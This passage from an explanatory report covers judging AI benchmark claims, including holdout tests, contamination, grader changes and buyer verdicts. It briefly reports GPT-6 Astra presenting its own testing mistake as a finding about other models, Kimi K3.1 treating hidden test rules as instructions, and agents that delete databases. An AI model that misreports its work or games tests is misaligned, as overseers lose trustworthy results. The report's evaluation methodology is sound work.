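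With so few tasks, the size of the lead is uncertain. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from one task to another, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. A measured lead of 17 points would then probably be real, but the true lead could easily be 5 points or 30.

The 17-point gap is good evidence about work like Epoch AI's, but it does not show that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Two models can also tie on a broad index and have opposite strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that, when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored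 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index and 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A buyer whose work differs from Epoch AI's should therefore run a different test.

An average of 65% also doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that every task would have been sent back for correction if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An editor who missed that mistake would have published a false result, even if the report had met most of the criteria.

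The task set also leaves out work that AI can already do. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The average score on the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of the staff's work a model could handle.

### Freelance projects and the customer's standard

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its rule is stricter, because a project counts only if people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The AI gets no credit for meeting most of a client's requirements.

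When the index first came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the newer models also had better supporting software, so the models alone don't account for all of it. For a client who wants finished projects, the source of the improvement matters little as long as the same software comes with the model.

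### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Coding benchmarks usually count a change as correct if it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also care whether the code is readable, fits the project's design and doesn't break other code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents.

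A low acceptance rate could have meant only that the maintainers were strict, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points lower than the automatic ones on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

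The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The agents also couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments, though human programmers normally can, so the study supports a claim only about first drafts. An agent that could fix its code after one round of comments might still save a maintainer a lot of time.

Because it would be slow and expensive to have maintainers review every attempt by every new model, maintainers wrote detailed criteria in advance for each task in the FrontierCode benchmark, spending more than 40 hours per task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. These criteria make the standard repeatable, but the score is still a prediction of what maintainers would do. Examiners can check that prediction by having maintainers who didn't write the criteria review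 a random sample of the solutions.

### Why a score falls under new conditions

A score can fall because the new items are harder, because the grader has changed, or because the system overfitted to the old items. The METR study controlled for strict reviewers by having them judge human work. The other explanations need separate checks.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) shows how much the grader can affect scores. The researchers strengthened the hidden tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests had never run. They then created plausible but wrong repairs that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs. The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.6 points on average, and the first-place agent dropped to fifth.

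Those drops are about as large as the ones on MaxxBench, although the tasks had not changed. An examiner who introduces a new grader should mark the old answers with both graders before blaming the system for a lower score. Altered tasks can also contain new mistakes, such as a test that contradicts the new instructions. OpenAI found many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so this is a realistic risk. A programmer who hasn't seen the tests will reveal many such faults by solving a sample of the altered tasks.

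To find out whether the new items are harder, the examiner can run reference systems or people on both versions. The best reference is one that can't have overfitted, such as an older model whose training ended before anyone published the old items. If $s$ is the score of the system under test and $r$ is the reference's score, the excess drop is

$$D = (s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}) - (r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}).$$

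Suppose a developer claims 94% on 1,000 published tax questions, and the examiner commissions 400 new ones:

| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| Older reference system | 85% | 77% | 8 points |

The new questions seem to be about 8 points harder, which leaves an excess drop of 6 points. This figure is calculated from four scores, each with its own chance error. Its standard error is 3.2 points if those errors are independent, or about 2.3 points if the two systems' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5. The evidence that the system did worse than expected is therefore moderate at best, and much weaker than the 14-point drop alone would suggest.

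Subtracting points also assumes that harder questions lower both systems' scores by the same number of points, but a system close to 100% usually drops less. An alternative is to compare the odds of a pass, meaning the number of passes per failure. The reference's odds fell from 5.7 to 3.3, a factor of 1.7. If the other system's odds had fallen by the same factor, it would have scored about 90% on the new questions, so its excess drop would be 10 points instead of 6. Neither scale is always right, but the choice of scale matters less when the reference scores about as well as the system under test.

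Even a clear excess drop doesn't prove overfitting. The reference corrects for difficulties that both systems share, but not for weaknesses particular to the system under test. If the new questions involve longer documents, for instance, the system may score lower because it is poor at reading long documents. Testing it on new questions that don't involve long documents would show whether this explains the drop.

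Human performance can also serve as the reference. Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that came out nearly a decade ago. It suspected that the models knew a lot about the game from their training, so it also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. This increase doesn't prove that the model didn't depend on prior knowledge, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Epoch AI estimates that top human players win 85% of games in the original and about 95% in the sequel.

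The human players' odds of winning are therefore about 3.4 times as high in the sequel. If Astra's odds had improved by the same factor, it would have won 41% of its games. The 6-point shortfall is small, particularly since the human figures are estimates. Familiarity with the old game therefore probably gave the model little advantage. People are a less reliable comparison when a change affects them differently from models. For example, a programmer would barely notice having to use lowercase filenames but might be slow to learn an unfamiliar project that a model can read in seconds.

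### When old and new scores move together

Results from many systems can replace a single reference. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested large numbers of image classifiers on familiar and new kinds of pictures, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife. (Evan Miller wrote the earlier paper on error bars.) In many cases, a classifier's accuracy on the old pictures predicted its accuracy on the new ones very closely. If $z$ converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, which stretches out the scores near 0% and 100%, the results lay near a straight line:

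$$z(\text{new}) = a + b\,z(\text{old}).$$

Accuracy usually fell on the new pictures, but it fell by a predictable amount, and the better classifiers stayed ahead. The rebuilt ImageNet showed the same pattern. When original and new accuracy follow a line like this, an examiner can use it to predict how a new system should do under the new conditions. A system that scores well below the line has lost more accuracy than the difficulty of the new conditions would explain.

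Miller and colleagues didn't find this line everywhere. The relationship was much weaker for some artificially distorted pictures and for slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital. Two programs could do equally well on slides from the old hospitals but differ widely on slides from the new one. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the relationship was sometimes reversed, so the program with the best score on the old test could do worse than others under the new conditions. They argue that earlier studies missed this partly because they included too narrow a range of programs.

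A system built differently can also lie far from the line. In 2021 OpenAI compared a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet with its CLIP model, which had learned from pictures and captions on the web. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the standard classifier scored 25% and CLIP scored 60%. A line based only on classifiers trained on ImageNet would have badly underestimated CLIP's score on the sketches. A past relationship is therefore a reasonable guide for a new system of the same type, but a system with different training data or methods needs its own transfer test.

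Scores on two versions of FrontierCode show how an examiner might use the idea. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files on average, and the criteria are stricter. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
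| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

Gemini's drop is twice as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but that alone is not a sign of overfitting. Apart from SWE-2, Cognition's own model, the models lie within 2 points of a straight line on which each extra point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.7 extra points on version 2.0. The harder tasks widen the gaps between the models' scores. For SWE-2, the line predicts a score of about 33.5%, almost 10 points above its actual score.

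SWE-2 may be overfitted to tasks like those in version 1.1, or it may be unusually weak at large changes. Five models, two of them far ahead of the other three, are also weak evidence for a line. Cognition could learn more by writing new tasks of the same size and kind as those in version 1.1 and running all six models on them. If SWE-2 fell behind on these tasks too, overfitting would be the more likely explanation.

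## Deciding whether to accept a claim

A buyer, editor or regulator who receives a finished score can rarely run every check described so far. They need to know what to ask first and what to conclude when an answer is missing. They can reach one of three verdicts:

- *Accept as stated.* Someone has tested the same system on unseen items of the kind that the claim covers, and the result agrees with the claim within the margin of error.
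- *Accept in a narrower form.* The evidence supports only a lower score, fewer kinds of work, or the items in the test. For example, "94% on tax questions" may shrink to "94% on these 1,000 public tax questions", which NIST would call benchmark accuracy.
- *Treat as untested.* The evidence has no bearing on the claim. The system may still be excellent, but the reader should decide as if the vendor had published no score.

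If a sound holdout test gives a much lower score than the vendor's, the reader should accept the claim only with the holdout score in place of the vendor's.

A press release often makes several claims that deserve different verdicts. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, advises authors to keep a table that links each claim to the run or log behind it and records whether anyone has checked that evidence. If the evidence is missing, the author should weaken the claim or ask whoever holds the data. A reader can make the same table for someone else's claims. The claims "94% accurate" and "ready for hospitals" would get separate rows, and the vendor may have evidence for only one.

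### What to ask for, and in what order

The cheapest questions should come first, because an answer may settle the matter before anyone pays for a new test.

| Ask for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| 1. The exact claim, including the system's version and settings, the attempts allowed per item, the cost per task and the kind of work covered | Treat the claim as untested, because there is nothing definite to check |
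| 2. Who could see the items, and when the system's training ended | Assume that the items leaked, and accept the score only for those items |
| 3. How many versions, runs and benchmarks the developers tried | Assume that the score is the best of many |
| 4. Item-by-item results, with the scores of a weak baseline and an empty submission | Don't accept any claim about hard items or a narrow lead over a rival |
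| 5. A score on unseen items, with their number and the name of whoever ran the test | Treat any claim about new items as untested |
| 6. A transfer test under the conditions of use | Accept the claim only for the conditions tested |

Le would first check a language model test for contamination, and would treat scores on public benchmarks as upper bounds. This is usually sensible, but public scores aren't always upper bounds, because a faulty answer key can also make them too low, as happened with FrontierMath.

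A vendor may have a good reason to withhold an answer, such as a client's confidentiality, but the reader still lacks the evidence needed to accept the claim.

### An invented case

In this invented case, an insurer wants software that picks the policy clause that applies to each customer's claim. A vendor reports 94% on 1,000 public items. When the insurer asks, the vendor says that this was the best score from 30 configurations and that the items were online before the system's training ended.

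The insurer runs a weak baseline, a simple keyword search, on the same 1,000 items, and the search solves 700. The vendor's system solves all of those and 240 of the other 300, so it scores 80% on the items that the baseline fails.

An outside examiner then writes 400 new items to match the public ones and runs the winning configuration on them once. The system solves 340. Finally, the insurer tries the system on 200 of its own past cases, and it solves 142.

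| Test | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Public items | 94% | ± 1.5 points |
| Public items that the baseline fails | 80% | ± 4.5 points |
| Matched holdout items | 85% | ± 3.5 points |
| The insurer's own cases | 71% | ± 6.3 points |

The public score is 9 points above the holdout score, and the standard error of that gap is 1.9 points, so chance error in the two scores can't explain it. Picking the best-scoring of the 30 configurations would explain only about 2.3 points on average if all of them would really pass 85% of such items, and less if their errors were correlated. The other 7 points or so could come from leaked items, repeated tuning on the public set, or new items that are harder despite the matching. The insurer can stop relying on the 94% without knowing the cause.

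The gap is much larger on the hard items. If 70% of the holdout items are also easy and the system solved all 280 of those, it solved only 60 of the other 120, or 50%. That is a 30-point drop on the hard items, compared with 9 points overall. The 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points even if exactly 120 items are hard. If the system missed 2% of the easy items, its score on the hard ones would be about 55%. The examiner can check the share of easy items with little effort by running the keyword search on the holdout items too.

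The system may have scored lower on the insurer's own cases because more of them are hard. A system that solves every easy case and half of the hard ones would score 71% on a set in which 58% of the cases are hard. If the keyword search solved only about 84 of the 200 cases, the harder mix alone could explain the drop. If the search solved 140, the system would probably have particular trouble with this insurer's cases.

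The insurer should accept the claim in this narrower form:

> The tested configuration, with one attempt per item, picks the right clause for about 85% of items like those in the public test (95% interval 81.5% to 88.5%). If it solves every item that a keyword search can solve, it solves about half of the rest. On 200 of this insurer's past cases, it picked the right clause 71% of the time (65% to 77%).

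### How much evidence to demand

Whether 71% is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. If a right answer saves an amount $s$ and a wrong one costs $c$, the insurer gains from using the system when its pass rate is above

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

Suppose that a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $40 to fix. The insurer would break even if the system were right 89% of the time. With 10,000 cases a year, it would gain $23,000 at 94% accuracy but lose about $80,000 at 71%. If a clerk checked every answer, a right one might save only $2, but a wrong one would cost only $3. The break-even accuracy would fall to 60%, and the insurer could reasonably buy the system even at 71%.

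A further test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the break-even rate were 30%, the vendor's figure could be 60 points too high without making the purchase a mistake. If the break-even rate were 89%, the insurer would need evidence, but a small test could be enough. For example, if the system solved 36 of 50 past cases, the exact 95% interval would run from 58% to 84%, which is entirely below break-even. The insurer could therefore test in two stages and pay for the second only if the first left the decision in doubt.

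The formula gives every mistake the same weight. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that some failures of AI agents only put a result in the wrong format, while others delete a company's database. A buyer who faces the more serious failures needs to know the average score, the worst outcomes, and whether the system behaves the same way each time. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability, which includes consistency from run to run, improved only marginally, though current models may differ. The researchers recommend stating with any claim whether a person will check the work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system that works alone.

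### What official bodies ask for

Most official guidance recommends unseen test data or asks about it, without making it compulsory.

NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to use unseen data. In January 2026, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to invite comments on a first draft, AI 800-2. According to the Princeton comment, the draft covers choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, analysing uncertainty, sharing test details, and qualifying the claims evaluators make from the test.

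In July 2026, ten governments and public bodies, including the US, the UK and the European Union, built on that draft through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Their *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly recommends a holdout set. It advises outside evaluators to use a handful of items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

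This split protects the score from the evaluator's tuning but not from contamination, so the network also suggests keeping questions or answers private. A fifth of a 1,000-item benchmark is 200 items, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the network notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need most of its items for tuning.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the agency's reviewers need to know whether a medical device's test data are independent of its training data, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites, and whether the manufacturer kept the test data from the developers. It says manufacturers should name the sites, give the collection dates, describe the limits of the data, and process test data only in ways that match real use.

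However, the document was still a draft in July 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026). In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way. Manufacturers probably still have good reason to follow the recommendation, because the FDA decides whether the device can go on sale. Separate FDA guidance on planned updates to AI devices, summarised by the law firm King & Spalding, goes further and recommends test data that was not used to train the system, generally from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data. Such a test would have shown that the pneumonia detector did worse in new hospitals.

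The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest to a requirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, but companies that sign it commit to its terms. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a flaw in the test, it must carry over to real conditions, and others must be able to repeat it. A score inflated by leaked test items would lack internal validity, so signatories have to deal with contamination in some way. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company can't find anyone qualified.

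These rules apply only to the most advanced models, and the tests check for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks. A company usually benefits from a low score on such a test, so the more worrying error is missing an ability the model has, but a holdout set mainly protects against overstating one. The EU's Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered approach that reserves the more rigorous and costly safety tests for some models. Similarly, standards for simulation evidence require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

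### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

These documents mainly address evaluators and developers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for everyone who publishes a coding score: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The following information would accompany the score:

- how people reviewed the benchmark, and which items they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the instructions don't mention
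- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leakage
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI, which withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-bench Pro. Each time, OpenAI published its findings but not its judgement of each task, so others can't remove the tasks it found faulty and recalculate the scores.

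He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no scores for rival models and did not say what the test contains or how it was checked. Under the procedure above, any claim based on that score counts as untested.

The proposal would make many faults easier to find. Reviewing hundreds of coding tasks takes skilled engineers a long time, but publishing the list of faulty tasks afterwards takes almost no extra work. One item on Ganhotra's list, publishing the hidden requirements of a benchmark's tests, could backfire if the tests are still in use. Later models may train on those requirements, and Kimi K3.1 already applied hidden test rules as if they were instructions. Correcting the instructions or the tests would be safer.

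The list also covers the benchmark more than the developer's conduct. It omits the number of versions the developer tried, so the invented vendor could supply a complete audit trail and still advertise the best of 30 scores. A buyer would need to ask separately how many versions the vendor tried.

### Cost, delay and small organisations

If each of the 600 new items in the invented case cost $15 to write and mark, the two tests would cost $9,000, far less than a year's losses from buying the wrong system. Long coding tasks cost far more to write and mark, and most buyers could not afford enough of them to be useful, so they would have to share a test or rely on an outside examiner. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should do first. The order in the table above is one answer, since a vendor can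 answer the first three questions from its own records.

Testing also takes time, and a vendor may release a new version before the examiner finishes testing the old one. The insurer can reduce the delay by keeping its 200 cases and rerunning them on each version. The scores stay useful as long as the vendor doesn't train on the cases or learn which ones its system failed, which is hard to guarantee if the system runs on the vendor's servers. The insurer can also use the system on a small scale during testing if people can catch and reverse its mistakes, but it should wait if a mistake could do permanent harm.

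It is harder to answer the objection that strict standards favour large companies. A large company can pay for private test items and outside evaluators, while a start-up with an equally good system may have to accept the verdict "untested". But lax standards also favour large companies, because they can afford to try more versions and publish the best score.

A shared testing service would help small developers more than lower standards would. NIST's new programme of tests on hidden data is open to anyone who accepts its rules, and NIST (2026) promises to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that developers learn how their models compare with others without organising a test themselves. The help is very limited for now, because the programme started with three tests and results from one model, and will accept only a few more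 of each in its first phase.

A small vendor can also avoid most of the expense by claiming less. For example, it can write "94% on a public benchmark, the best of 30 configurations, not yet tested on new items", and a reader can accept this as stated if the vendor's records support it.
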